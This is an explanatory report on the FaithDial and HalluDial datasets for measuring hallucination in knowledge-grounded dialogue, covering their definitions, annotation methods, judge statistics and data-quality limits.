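# FaithDial and HalluDial: measuring hallucination and faithfulness in knowledge-grounded dialogue

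## What a grounded reply is and what counts as faithful

In knowledge-grounded dialogue, a system receives the conversation so far and a knowledge snippet at each turn, usually a sentence or two from Wikipedia, and writes the next reply. The reply should fit the conversation, and what it asserts should come from the snippet. Language models often add information that the snippet does not support. Researchers call these additions hallucinations and have built datasets to measure how common they are.

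This report covers two of those datasets. *FAITHDIAL* (Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2022) contains 5,649 conversations from an older dataset, in which hired workers rewrote unsupported replies so that the snippet supports them. *HalluDial* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2024) pairs 4,094 such conversations with 146,856 replies, most of them written by language models, and labels whether each reply contains a hallucination.

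### Wizard of Wikipedia

Both datasets derive from the same human conversations, collected for *Wizard of Wikipedia* (Dinan, Roller and colleagues, 2018). Each conversation paired two crowdworkers to chat about one of 1,365 topics, such as commuting or Gouda cheese. One worker played a curious learner, called the "apprentice" in that paper and the "seeker" in FaithDial. The other, the "wizard", played someone who knows the subject.

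Before each of the wizard's turns, a search system showed the wizard Wikipedia passages that the seeker could not see. These were the opening paragraphs of the articles that best matched the latest turns, plus the first ten sentences of the article on the topic. The wizard clicked on the one sentence most relevant to the reply, or on "no sentence used", and then typed the reply. Later work treats the clicked sentence as the knowledge snippet. The dataset contains 22,311 dialogues and 201,999 turns.

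The wizards were told not to parrot the sentence but to work it into a relevant reply, in a fun and engaging way if possible. Dinan and colleagues observed both speakers mixing facts with personal feelings, and *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features* (2021) notes that people naturally embellish and personalise a conversation even when they are discussing a document. When Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, had two linguists check 200 of the wizards' replies, 62% contained something that the snippet did not support. This is fine in a chat between two people, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to train or test a system that has to stick to its source. They first need to define what sticking to the source means.

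### The formal definition, and a reply that fails it

FaithDial's answer borrows from logic. Take a reply $u_n$, a conversation history $\mathcal{H}$ and a set of knowledge sentences $\mathcal{K}_n$. The reply is faithful to the knowledge if and only if

$$\exists\, \Gamma_n \subseteq \mathcal{K}_n,\ \Gamma_n \neq \emptyset,\ \text{such that}\ \Gamma_n \models u_n .$$

The symbol $\models$ stands for entailment, which means that the reply must be true whenever everything in $\Gamma_n$ is true. The condition does not require the snippet to be true in fact. The definition also lists the history as a given, but the condition does not use it.

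Dziri and colleagues take "non-empty" to mean that a reply must rest on at least one fact and may rest on several. Logically, the clause has almost no effect, because adding premises never destroys an entailment. A reply that is true by its form alone ("surfers either fear sharks or they don't") therefore passes with any snippet. The clause is better read as a statement of intent that replies should use the knowledge, and annotators have to carry out that intent.

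In an example from the FaithDial paper, a seeker who would love to learn to surf but is terrified of sharks asks whether the wizard surfs. The snippet defines surfing as riding on the forward or deep face of a moving wave, which usually carries the surfer towards the shore. In the original conversation, the wizard claimed to love surfing, described riding the face of a wave as exhilarating, and asked whether there were many sharks nearby. The annotators labelled this reply a partial hallucination because the snippet supports the part about the face of the wave but not the wizard's love of surfing.

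The paper presents the replacement as a model of the new dataset. In it, the wizard says that it cannot surf, that it is "just your virtual bot", and that it is sorry about the fear of sharks. It then asks whether the seeker knew that a surfer can ride either the forward or the deep face of a wave, which typically ends close to the shore. Only this question relates to the snippet. A definition of surfing does not entail that the speaker is a bot or cannot surf, so the approved reply is unfaithful by the formula.

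FaithDial's rules for the wizard require sentences of this kind. Besides keeping to the source, the wizard should ask follow-up questions, invite opinions, show sympathy when the seeker reports something very unfortunate, and admit ignorance when the snippet does not contain the answer. In a sample of 45 dialogues, 48% contained something the wizard could not answer from the snippet, and workers had rewritten on average 33% of the wizard's replies within a conversation as fallback replies of the "I don't know, but" sort.

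### Greetings, questions and opinions

Questions and greetings such as "Hello there!" have no truth value, so no text can entail them. A definition of faithfulness based on entailment must either count them as unfaithful or exclude them, and researchers have mostly excluded them.

Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) introduced the BEGIN benchmark in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. It sorts replies into three classes: fully attributable to the source, not attributable, and generic. The generic class includes greetings, vague acknowledgements and "I don't know about that". The researchers separated these replies because they thought that a metric should not penalize small talk as heavily as a misleading claim, and that admitting ignorance is better than making something up.

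The boundaries of the class are unclear. In their audit of Wizard of Wikipedia, Dziri and colleagues give "Are you a fan of hard rock?" as an example of a generic reply. Their example of entailment is a reply that opens with "I'm not sure" and then repeats the snippet's information about dragons. Like the bot's inability to surf, the speaker's uncertainty is not in the snippet, but the annotators evidently ignored it and judged the rest.

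The audit counts personal opinions, experiences and feelings as hallucinations unless the source supports them, and it counts an unsupported fact as a hallucination even if it is true. By that rule, "I like jazz too" is a hallucination when the snippet only describes where jazz comes from. Yet in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, Yang, Si and Lin (2025) include that sentence and "I love taking showers!" in sample replies they picked by hand from FaithDial. They show these samples to models before testing the models' faithfulness, so a model that imitates the samples well will produce replies the audit would mark as hallucinations.

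FaithDial also applies its definition loosely to inference. An appendix lists ways wizards restate knowledge and allows them to draw on common sense or the seeker's last turn. In one example, "She finished some of her work" becomes "She did not finish all of her work". A listener would normally draw that conclusion, but the first sentence does not entail the second, because someone who finished all of her work also finished some of it.

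In practice, the standard seems to be roughly that every claim about the topic must follow from the snippet as an ordinary reader would understand it, while remarks about being a bot or not knowing need no support. An off-the-shelf entailment classifier should be closer to the formula, and one trained on FaithDial's replies closer to the convention, so the two can label the surfing reply differently even when both work correctly.

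*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) had already offered a definition closer to this practice, which replaces logical consequence with a reader's judgement. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s". The basic test applies only to declarative sentences that make sense on their own. For other sentences, one first uses the conversation to spell out what the sentence means, then checks that meaning against the source alone. For example, "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released", which a passage giving Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports.

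### What may serve as support

HalluDial defines hallucination differently. Its prompt for judging replies counts information as a hallucination if it directly contradicts the given knowledge or if the judge cannot verify it from the "provided knowledge and dialogue context". The seeker's own words can therefore support a claim. Under this definition, the wizard's sympathy about the sharks is acceptable because the seeker mentioned the fear. Even the remark about being a bot has some support, since the prompts label the two speakers as human and assistant.

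HalluDial's looser wording suits conversation, but it can let through replies that repeat errors from earlier in the dialogue. Suppose the seeker had claimed that sharks never enter rivers and the reply repeated this as a fact. The reply would fail under FaithDial's definition, but a judge would have grounds to pass it under HalluDial's. The same holds for an error in one of the system's own earlier turns. HalluDial is also inconsistent on this point, because its prompt telling GPT-4 to write unverifiable replies mentions only the knowledge as the thing to check against.

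More recent benchmarks for long documents explicitly take the permissive approach. In *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025) pass a response if every claim in it either is supported by the prompt, meaning the document and the user's request together, or needs no support. A single unsupported claim that carries information fails the whole response. The second version of the benchmark, in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), keeps the same test prompts and updates the judge models.

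### Two meanings of "factuality"

Most researchers use "faithfulness" for agreement with the given text and "factuality" for agreement with the world. The distinction is standard, but the terms vary somewhat. Jacovi and colleagues, for example, speak of factuality with respect to either a given context or world knowledge.

A faithful reply is not always factual, and a factual reply is not always faithful. Surfing is popular in Hawaii, but a reply that adds this fact to the snippet above is unfaithful. If a snippet has a misprinted date, a reply that repeats the date is faithful but wrong. Yang and colleagues offer a proof that every faithful reply is factual, but it assumes that the given knowledge is part of world knowledge, meaning that the snippet is correct. The result follows trivially from that assumption and is false without it. Nobody can guarantee that the assumption holds for a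 system that answers from whatever documents a search returns.

Luo and colleagues use "factuality" and "faithfulness" differently. In HalluDial, a "factuality" hallucination is a reply that contradicts the snippet, and a "faithfulness" hallucination is one that adds something that can't be verified from the snippet. According to one snippet, wider use of the internet only came in 1995, when restrictions on commercial traffic were lifted. Their example of a factuality error is a reply in which the public already had unrestricted internet access in the early 1980s, and their example of a faithfulness error is a reply that adds a breakthrough in optical fibre in 1995. Both replies are unfaithful in the usual sense. Neither label depends on checking the reply against the world, so a low rate of "factuality" errors on HalluDial is not evidence that a model's knowledge of the world is accurate.

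The split may also be hard to apply. In a pilot for BEGIN, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate contradictions, unsupported additions and off-topic replies, but gave up because the boundaries were too hard to define and annotate. HalluDial avoids this difficulty by prompting GPT-4 separately for each type of error, so the label records the type GPT-4 was told to write.

### The numbers used to score a judge

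Whichever definition an evaluation adopts, someone or something has to apply it to thousands of replies. Usually that is a judge model, and researchers check its verdicts against human labels. The statistics for this check are standard but easy to misread. Jacovi and colleagues tested several prompts for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, as a judge. The counts below, recomputed from their published percentages, compare two of the prompts, which the paper calls the SimpleQA and JSON templates. (The percentages fit 406 responses, although the paper gives the total as 402.)

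| Human label | SimpleQA: flagged | SimpleQA: passed | JSON: flagged | JSON: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded (62) | 1 | 61 | 42 | 20 |
| Grounded (344) | 5 | 339 | 59 | 285 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. SimpleQA scores 83.7% and JSON scores 80.5%, although SimpleQA caught just one of the 62 ungrounded responses. Marking every response as grounded would have scored 84.7%, because the base rate, the share of responses that are ungrounded, is only 15.3% here.

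Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real hallucinations that the judge catches, which is 1.6% for SimpleQA and 67.7% for JSON. Specificity is the share of clean responses that it passes, which is 98.5% for SimpleQA and 82.8% for JSON. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain a hallucination, which is 1 in 6 for SimpleQA and 42 in 101 for JSON. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is 2.9 for SimpleQA and 51.5 for JSON on a scale of 100.

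F1 depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ in their choice. For the clean responses, the same verdicts give F1 scores of 91.1 and 87.8. Macro F1, which averages the scores for the two classes, is 47.0 and 69.7. Jacovi and colleagues treat "grounded" as the positive class, so their false positives are the hallucinations that the judge missed. They used macro F1 to choose the JSON template for GPT-4o, which looks right.

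Kappa corrects agreement for chance. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement one would expect if the judge handed out the same number of flags at random,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

SimpleQA gets 0.003, practically nothing, and JSON gets 0.40. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha do the same job for groups of human annotators.

Precision and accuracy both change with the share of ungrounded responses, even when the judge stays the same. If half of the responses had been ungrounded, the JSON judge, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would have had a precision of about 80% instead of 42%. The two parts of HalluDial differ in this way, with 23.6% of replies labeled as hallucinations in the part where models were trying to answer well and 66.7% in the part that contains errors written on request. A judge that passes everything would therefore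 have an accuracy of about 76% on the first part and 33% on the second. In tests by Luo and colleagues, Vicuna-13B, an open model, reached an accuracy of 76.2% on the first part, but its average recall over the two classes was 50.2%, close to the 50% that a judge would get by passing everything.

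## Labelling and rewriting replies by hand: FaithDial

Before 2022, researchers mostly tried to reduce hallucinations in dialogue by working on the models. Dziri and colleagues instead audited the training data in Wizard of Wikipedia and two similar datasets, and found unsupported content in more than 60% of the replies in each. They then repaired part of Wizard of Wikipedia by hand to create FaithDial.

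### The 2022 audit

The two other datasets were CMU-DoG, which contains conversations about films that draw on sections of Wikipedia articles, and TopicalChat, which covers many subjects and takes its facts from Wikipedia, Reddit and news articles. The researchers drew 200 replies at random from each dataset's training data. Two linguistics students, who had practised by writing out their reasons for 50 samples, judged whether each reply followed from the snippet alone. They agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa between 0.83 and 0.89.

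| Share of replies (%) | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, full | 19.7 | 61.4 | 46.8 |
| Hallucination, partial | 42.3 | 5.1 | 17.1 |
| Entailment | 24.1 | 16.2 | 22.9 |
| Entailed but uncooperative | 8.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Generic | 5.3 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

Full and partial hallucinations together make up 62.0%, 66.5% and 63.9% of the replies. With 200 replies from each dataset, the margin of error is about 7 points, which is too large to rank the datasets by these totals. The split between full and partial hallucinations differs much more. About two thirds of the hallucinating replies in Wizard of Wikipedia also contain something the snippet supports, while hardly any in CMU-DoG do.

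The researchers then had four crowdworkers label another 4,000 replies from Wizard of Wikipedia. The share of hallucinations was 74.4%, 12 points higher than in the smaller study. The researchers took this as confirmation of that study, and it does confirm that most replies contain unsupported content. But the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, and the crowdworkers probably applied the label more freely than the linguists did. This matters for FaithDial because crowdworkers produced its labels too.

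In the audit, Dziri and colleagues also tested whether models trained on such data hallucinate more than the people who wrote it. They trained three models on each dataset: GPT-2, a general language model from 2019; DoHA, which processes the document and the conversation separately; and CTRL, which adds control tokens that steer the model away from first-person talk and towards entailed content. The same two linguists judged 200 replies from each model on each dataset.

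| Replies with a hallucination (%) | Wizard of Wikipedia | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 62.0 | 66.5 | 63.9 |
| GPT-2 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 79.0 |
| DoHA | 68.5 | 72.5 | 78.0 |
| CTRL | 36.0 | 67.0 | 65.2 |

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models amplify hallucinations, except for CTRL on Wizard of Wikipedia. For some of the models, the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Two samples of 200 have to differ by about 9 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. GPT-2's increase reaches that size on all three datasets, but DoHA's is that large only on TopicalChat, and CTRL's increases on CMU-DoG and TopicalChat are about one point or less.

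GPT-2 amplified full hallucination more than the paper's text suggests. Dziri and colleagues report an increase of 19.2% on Wizard of Wikipedia, but 19.2 points is the rise in full and partial hallucinations combined. Full hallucinations alone rose from 19.7% to 66.0%, while partial ones fell from 42.3% to 15.2%. So GPT-2 learned the chatty parts of the human replies much better than the parts that used the snippet.

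Although CTRL's rate was low, 42.0% of its replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were faithful but uncooperative, and most of these copied large parts of the snippet without adapting them to the conversation. The researchers suggested several causes for amplification, including the training objective and the random sampling of words at test time, but did not test them. All of these models are far weaker than current ones, so the rates are of historical interest. The audit's more lasting result is that the human replies in these datasets are poor examples of faithfulness.

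### Five classes and six speech acts

The audit and FaithDial use the same two sets of labels. One set is named after BEGIN, the benchmark for testing metrics, but has five classes instead of the three that Dziri and colleagues used in the published benchmark. The audit illustrates each class with a reply from Wizard of Wikipedia.

| Class | What the snippet covers | What the wizard replied |
|---|---|---|
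| Entailment | Dragons feature in the myths of many cultures | Was not sure where dragons came from, but knew that they appear in myths around the world |
| Hallucination | Time-travel stories often involve changing history | Named a Harry Potter story as a favourite and praised its logic |
| Partial hallucination | Love covers many emotional and mental states | Agreed with the seeker that people portray romance as something impossible, then restated the snippet |
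| Generic | Hard rock began in the mid-1960s | Asked whether the seeker was a fan of hard rock |
| Uncooperative | Marketing serves to create, keep and satisfy customers | Restated the snippet to a seeker who could not find a job and had asked what the wizard did |

Only the uncooperative class depends on the conversation. It applies only to replies that the snippet entails, so a reply that contains invented information and doesn't address the question counts only as a hallucination.

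FaithDial's workers labelled each reply by answering a series of questions on the form in Dziri and colleagues, rather than picking a class from a list. They first judged whether the reply contained any facts, opinions or feelings that the snippet did not support. If it did, they recorded the type of unsupported content, whether something the seeker said had triggered it, and whether the reply also contained supported content. If it did not, they recorded whether the reply conveyed any supported thoughts or facts. A reply that conveyed none was generic. For a faithful reply, they then judged whether it was cooperative or ignored what the seeker had asked.

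One of the listed types of unsupported content is acknowledging information from the seeker. This explains the example about love, where the wizard's only fault was agreeing with what the seeker had just said. HalluDial's definition counts the dialogue as support, so the same reply might well not count as a hallucination there.

The second set of labels describes what a speaker is doing, whether or not the snippet supports the reply. It comes from Verbal Response Modes (VRM), a taxonomy of speech acts that William Stiles published in 1992. *Disclosure* reveals the speaker's own thoughts, feelings or experiences. *Edification* gives information that is objective in principle, such as what people can recycle. *Advisement* tries to guide what the other person does, and *confirmation* compares the two speakers' views, usually by agreeing or disagreeing. The last two labels are *question* and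 *acknowledgement*, which covers words like "Mmm" and "OK" that only show that the speaker has heard. A reply can have several of these labels.

The researchers classified the hallucinations by speech act. Disclosure, in which people talk about themselves, accounted for 50.9% of them in Wizard of Wikipedia, 56.2% in CMU-DoG and 61.5% in TopicalChat. The rest included facts from outside the snippet, whether true or false.

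Some of the labelled hallucinations are very mild. The dataset-hosting site Hugging Face previews 100 edited replies from FaithDial's test set next to the originals. One original calls green "great" and then gives its place in the spectrum, as the snippet does. The annotators labelled it a partial hallucination, presumably because of the compliment. Another says that Genghis Khan was the Great Khan and was born in 1162, which matches the snippet except that the snippet gives the year as approximate. The annotators labelled this a partial hallucination too, but the worker's replacement repeats both facts and still gives the year as exact. A high share of hallucinations in Wizard of Wikipedia therefore doesn't mean that the same share of its replies would mislead anyone.

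FaithDial's files store the labels beside the edited reply, but the labels describe the original one. A program that applied them to the edited replies would wrongly count most of FaithDial as hallucinated. Hugging Face's *A Faithful Benchmark for Information-Seeking Dialogue*, the download page for FaithDial, shows a sample record about a Madonna tour. The original reply gives the tour's start and end correctly, then asks whether the seeker can imagine being on the road for so long. It is labelled both "Hallucination" and "Entailment", which is how the files mark a partial hallucination.

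### How the workers edited the conversations

Dziri and colleagues say they edited old conversations instead of collecting new ones because the existing replies contained useful faithful material, correcting a reply is faster than writing one, and pairs of hallucinated and faithful versions of the same turn are useful for training. They also considered filtering out the bad replies, but this would have left gaps in the conversations or forced them to discard entire dialogues.

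They chose Wizard of Wikipedia because fewer of its replies needed replacing completely and because its snippets are short, averaging 27 words according to the audit, compared with 215 in CMU-DoG and 300 in TopicalChat. They kept only conversations that had a recorded snippet and that the seeker had started. They used all 764 of these in the validation set and all 791 in the test set, but the budget limited them to 4,094 in the training set, or 44%.

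What a worker did with a wizard's reply depended on its class:

- If the reply contained a hallucination, the worker removed the unsupported content and put in supported content.
- If it was generic, such as "That's nice", the worker added something from the snippet.
- If it was faithful but uncooperative, the worker made it fit the conversation without losing the support.
- If it was faithful and cooperative, the worker left it alone, apart from correcting grammar and typing errors.

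Workers had to paraphrase the snippet as much as they could without changing its meaning. They were not allowed to copy segments of it, and automatic checks helped to enforce this rule. When the snippet did not answer the seeker's question, the wizard had to admit not knowing the answer and then continue by presenting the snippet in an engaging way.

When the wizard's new reply made the seeker's next turn incoherent, the worker rewrote that turn too. In the surfing conversation, the seeker originally responded to the wizard's question about sharks by talking about the Gulf of Mexico. The edited reply no longer asks about sharks, so the worker had the seeker ask whether there are waves outside the ocean. According to the next snippet, waves suitable for surfing also occur in lakes and rivers.

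This is a sensible way to make the dialogue flow, but it reverses the usual order. In Wizard of Wikipedia, the seeker spoke first and the wizard then looked for a suitable sentence. In FaithDial, the snippets were already fixed and a worker could adjust the question to suit the next snippet, so some of the questions are probably easier to answer from the snippet than a real person's would be.

The researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Candidates had to live in the United States or Canada and pass a 20-question test. During a pilot of about 60 tasks, the researchers emailed workers about their mistakes, and afterwards they removed those whose work was poor. During the main round, a linguistics student checked about ten tasks per worker every day, rejected bad work and blocked people who kept making the same mistakes. Ten workers remained.

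### What the quality figures rest on

FaithDial has 5,649 conversations with 50,761 utterances, about nine per conversation. The workers edited 21,447 of the wizard's roughly 25,300 replies (84.7%) and 7,172 of the seeker's turns (28.1%).

Dziri and colleagues classed 71.4% of the original replies as hallucinated, 20.9% as faithful and the remaining 7.7% as generic or uncooperative. That means 79.1% needed replacing, but 84.7% were edited. The difference of 5.6 points, about 1,400 replies, probably comes from corrections of grammar and typing errors in faithful replies. The paper describes these shares as an audit of all of Wizard of Wikipedia, but in the procedure it sets out, workers label only the conversations chosen for editing, about a quarter of the original dataset.

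To check the finished dataset, Dziri and colleagues gave 500 edited replies to three new workers and took the majority verdict on each. The result was 94.4% faithful and 5.6% hallucinated, or 472 replies and 28. If the 500 are a simple random sample, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.944 \times 0.056}{500}} \approx 0.0103,$$

which gives a 95% margin of error of about 2.0 points. The true share of faithful replies would then lie between roughly 92% and 96%. Across the whole dataset, that leaves somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 wizard replies with a hallucination, including perhaps 140 to 280 in the test set, where evaluators use them as reference replies.

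The real uncertainty is larger because the 500 replies aren't independent. Ten people wrote the edits, and someone who misunderstands a rule will break it repeatedly. If this doubled the variance, the margin would grow to about 2.9 points. It is also unclear whose edits the judges saw. In the previous step, three new workers had edited 500 replies to test agreement, and according to the paper, the judges then assessed "the same 500 edited responses". If these were the new workers' versions rather than the released ones, the 94.4% measures how well people can follow the instructions and is only indirect evidence of the dataset's quality.

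The paper's headline comparison, 94.4% faithful in FaithDial against 20.9% in the original, also mixes two standards. The 20.9% comes from the labels workers assigned before editing, and it leaves out uncooperative replies even though the snippet supports them. The 94.4% comes from judges who were asked only about faithfulness. Hallucination rates give a fairer comparison, with 5.6% in FaithDial against 71.4% in the original, or 62% by the linguists' figure. On any of these comparisons, the editing removed the great majority of the unsupported content.

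Dziri and colleagues report agreement (Fleiss' kappa) of 0.75 on the BEGIN classes and 0.61 on the speech acts. Both count as substantial on the scale they cite, though 0.61 is at the bottom of that band. The audit gives the same two values, also for three workers and 500 replies. This may be a coincidence, but the figures may also come from a single round of labelling, in which case they don't independently confirm each other. Dziri and colleagues also compared the majority's labels with the existing ones and found F1 scores of 90% for the classes and 81% for the speech acts.

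These figures all concern labels. The researchers say there is no straightforward way to measure agreement on edits, and they argue that workers who identify speech acts reliably will generally write reasonable edits too. That is plausible, but they did not test it. Two workers can agree that a reply is a partial hallucination and then write replacements of very different quality. Three people had rewritten the same 500 replies, so judges could have rated all three versions of each to measure how much the quality of an edit depends on the writer.

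There is better evidence that workers followed the ban on copying. Dziri and colleagues compared the two datasets on *coverage*, the share of a reply's words that also occur in the snippet, and on *density*, the average length of the passages it copies. Coverage is similar, but density is always low in FaithDial and often high in the original. The workers still used the snippet's words, but broke up its phrases. A few replies are still near-copies. In Hugging Face's preview, one reply about the harsh treatment of students after the American Revolutionary War differs from its snippet by little more than an opening "Well" and a plural.

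### What the design costs

Paraphrasing can introduce errors that copying would avoid. One snippet in the preview describes the idea of a broken heart as "believed to be universal", and the edited reply simply calls it universal. Another says that paramedics often have a higher grade than emergency medical technicians, and the reply leaves out "often". Neither snippet entails its reply, though a reader may find the changes harmless. A third snippet has lost the dash in a range of wavelengths, so it puts green light at "495570 nm". The worker repeated that number, which made the reply faithful to the snippet but wildly wrong.

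The small team's habits also show in the style of the replies. Ten people made 21,447 edits to the wizard's replies, an average of more than 2,000 each. Six of the 100 replies in the preview open with "Speaking of", and many turn the snippet into a question that begins with "did you know" or "have you". Some of this is because the rules ask the wizard to keep the conversation going. The results are livelier than the faithful replies in the original dataset, which almost all gave plain information, while 35.5% of FaithDial's faithful replies add a follow-up question. But a model trained on FaithDial learns these habits along with faithfulness, and a classifier may too. FaithCritic's faithful examples come largely from the ten editors, while its hallucinated ones come from the original writers, so style can help a classifier tell them apart.

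The rule for unanswerable questions has the most visible effect. In about a third of the replies in the preview, the wizard admits that it does not know something or is a bot, and in most of these it goes on to restate the snippet. The share in the full dataset is probably lower, because the preview shows only replies with a hallucination label from the first few dozen conversations. When a seeker asks how to deal with a broken heart, the wizard says that it cannot solve that, but that the seeker may be curious to know "it has 3000 years of history". When another asks for the largest city in the United Kingdom, the wizard says it is not sure, although the original reply had said that it was probably London.

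Dziri and colleagues had a linguist examine what prompted the fallback replies in their sample of 45 conversations. Personal questions prompted 30% of them and requests for opinions 20%. The other half followed objective questions about the topic. A person could often have answered these, and the original wizard often did.

Some of the wizard's ignorance arises only because it is given one snippet at a time. In one conversation, a snippet about Guns N' Roses names Axl Rose as the vocalist, and the wizard lists the members of the band. The seeker then asks who the lead vocalist is. The snippet for the new turn covers only record sales, so the wizard says that it doesn't know and gives the sales. The worker followed the rules, but a real system would usually still have the earlier snippet in its context, and an evaluator who uses this reply as the reference would reward the system for ignoring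 that snippet.

The rule does teach something useful. Three annotators judged how two models handled 200 unanswerable questions from the test data. A model trained on FaithDial responded appropriately 83.2% of the time, against 33.3% for one trained on Wizard of Wikipedia. (The models also used different training methods, so the data may not account for the whole difference.)

But models can overlearn the rule. In *CHARP*, Ghaddar, Alfonso-Hermelo and colleagues (2024) tested models on questions where the snippet always contained the answer and a distracting fact. Human annotators counted how often a model replied that it didn't know but then restated some or all of the snippet. Three models trained on FaithDial did this in 3% to 7% of replies when the last question made sense on its own, and in 12% to 14% when it depended on earlier turns, which these models tend to ignore. Ghaddar and colleagues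 trace the error to FaithDial's annotation guide.

One of the three was Llama-2-7B, an open model from 2023. They also tested it without the training, giving it three worked examples in the prompt instead. The untrained version never made this error, while the trained version made it in 7% of replies to the easier questions and 13% of replies to the harder ones. But the untrained version answered the question and added unsupported information in 34% and 37% of its replies, which the trained version never did.

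## Labelling replies with a language model: HalluDial

FaithDial took ten trained workers, a pilot and daily checks to produce about 21,000 edited replies. Luo and colleagues wanted a much larger dataset that also located and explained each error, and they considered human annotation too slow and expensive. They used GPT-4 (gpt-4-1106-preview) to label 91,785 replies by other models and to write another 36,714 replies with deliberate errors.

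HalluDial's conversations come from FaithDial. HalluDial and the FaithDial training set that Dziri and colleagues released both have 4,094 dialogues with 18,357 wizard turns, so HalluDial evidently uses all of the training set and none of the test set. Each turn supplies a context, meaning a snippet plus the conversation so far.

### Errors made while trying to answer well

To collect spontaneous hallucinations, Luo and colleagues gave every context to five models, all now long outdated: Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B, Vicuna-33B, Llama-2-70B and GPT-3.5-turbo. They prompted each model to write one reply of at most 80 words that fit the conversation and made only claims the snippet and conversation could support. They gave no worked examples and set the temperature to 1.0, which makes the choice of words fairly random.

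GPT-4 then received each reply with the snippet, the conversation, three worked examples and FaithDial's own reply for that turn as a reference. It had to decide whether the reply contained a hallucination by HalluDial's definition and, if so, identify the faulty part and explain the fault. It ran at temperature 0 to keep the labels stable. GPT-4 found hallucinations in 21,706 replies and none in the other 70,079, a hallucination rate of 23.65%.

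GPT-4 was prompted to evaluate each segment of the reply first, but the required format opens with "Yes" or "No". Since a language model writes from left to right, GPT-4 gave its verdict before writing any explanation. The stored explanations are therefore better read as justifications of the labels than as the reasoning that led to them.

### Errors written on request

To induce hallucinations, Luo and colleagues gave GPT-4 the snippet, the conversation and the reference reply, and used two prompts to generate two bad replies for every context. One reply had to contradict the snippet, and the other had to include information that the snippet cannot verify. Both had to be plausible, match the tone of the reference and be at most six words longer than it. GPT-4 also located and explained the error in the same output. Luo and colleagues say that this part simulates people who use a model to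 produce disinformation. They added FaithDial's 18,357 replies, unchanged, as clean cases.

| Part | Writer of the reply | Basis of the label | Replies | Labelled as hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous | Five models | GPT-4's verdict | 91,785 | 21,706 |
| Induced, contradiction | GPT-4 | The prompt asked for one | 18,357 | 18,357 |
| Induced, unverifiable | GPT-4 | The prompt asked for one | 18,357 | 18,357 |
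| Induced, clean | FaithDial | Assumed clean | 18,357 | 0 |
| Total | | | 146,856 | 58,420 |

Luo and colleagues do not describe checking whether GPT-4 wrote the intended error. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) did check this in *K-FinHallu*, a similar benchmark for Korean financial chatbots. In their training data, a model rated whether each planted error was the intended type and sounded natural, and this filter removed about 15% of the dialogues. In the test data, people reviewed every planted error and corrected it where necessary. The task was different, so the 15% is only a rough guide to how often GPT-4 may have failed on HalluDial.

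One of the examples that Luo and colleagues print is a hallucination of the wrong type. According to the snippet, people in surveys in Europe and the United States most often associate purple with royalty and magic. GPT-4's reply, meant to contradict this, is that in surveys in Asia and Africa the colour was green. Both statements could be true, so the reply is correctly labelled a hallucination, but it is an unverifiable addition rather than a contradiction.

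### What a record contains

Luo and colleagues show a complete record in the dataset's repository. It is probably an induced one, since the reply flatly contradicts the snippet and is written in FaithDial's chatty tone.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Wider use of the internet came only in 1995, after restrictions on commercial traffic ended |
| Dialogue history | The seeker wonders about a world without the internet, the wizard recalls that access was once rare, and the seeker asks for more |
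| Response | By the late 1980s the internet was "widely accessed at homes and businesses across the globe" |
| Target: label | "Yes", meaning that the reply contains a hallucination |
| Target: located error | The claim about homes and businesses in the late 1980s |
| Target: rationale | Broad use did not begin until 1995, when the restrictions ended |

The record also has a dialogue number and a turn number. The label, the located error and the rationale are in a single passage of free text, so a user has to extract the label from the first word and the error from a quotation in the middle. No documented field records which model wrote a spontaneous reply or what type of error was induced, so anyone comparing the five models, or comparing contradictions with additions, would have to reconstruct that information.

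### What the human ratings cover

Luo and colleagues collected human ratings of models' judgements, but not of the stored labels. They had three models judge replies from the test set: GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and HalluJudge, a judge model they had trained on HalluDial. They sampled 850 cases in which the models had found a hallucination. Two people and GPT-4o rated whether the located error and the explanation were right, and the three agreed very closely (an average kappa of 0.90). The raters accepted 83.4% of GPT-3.5-turbo's judgements, 89.4% of GPT-4's and 93.7% of HalluJudge's. These ratings appear under "Human" in the results table, although GPT-4o was one of the three raters.

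The ratings are decent evidence that GPT-4 usually has a good reason when it flags a reply. They don't show how many hallucinations it misses, because the raters saw no replies that the models had passed. The sample may also have been fairly easy, since about 70% of the test replies that GPT-4 flags, going by the published scores, belong to the induced part, where the error is deliberate.

Missed hallucinations could be numerous, because each percentage point of them among the 70,079 passed replies means about 700 wrong labels. A quick check would be to read 200 of these replies at random, which would estimate the rate to within about 3 percentage points if about 5% contain a hallucination. There seems to be no published audit of this kind. In the HalluDial datasheet, Luo and colleagues answer "No" to the question about errors and noise, on the grounds that widely used models generated the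 data automatically.

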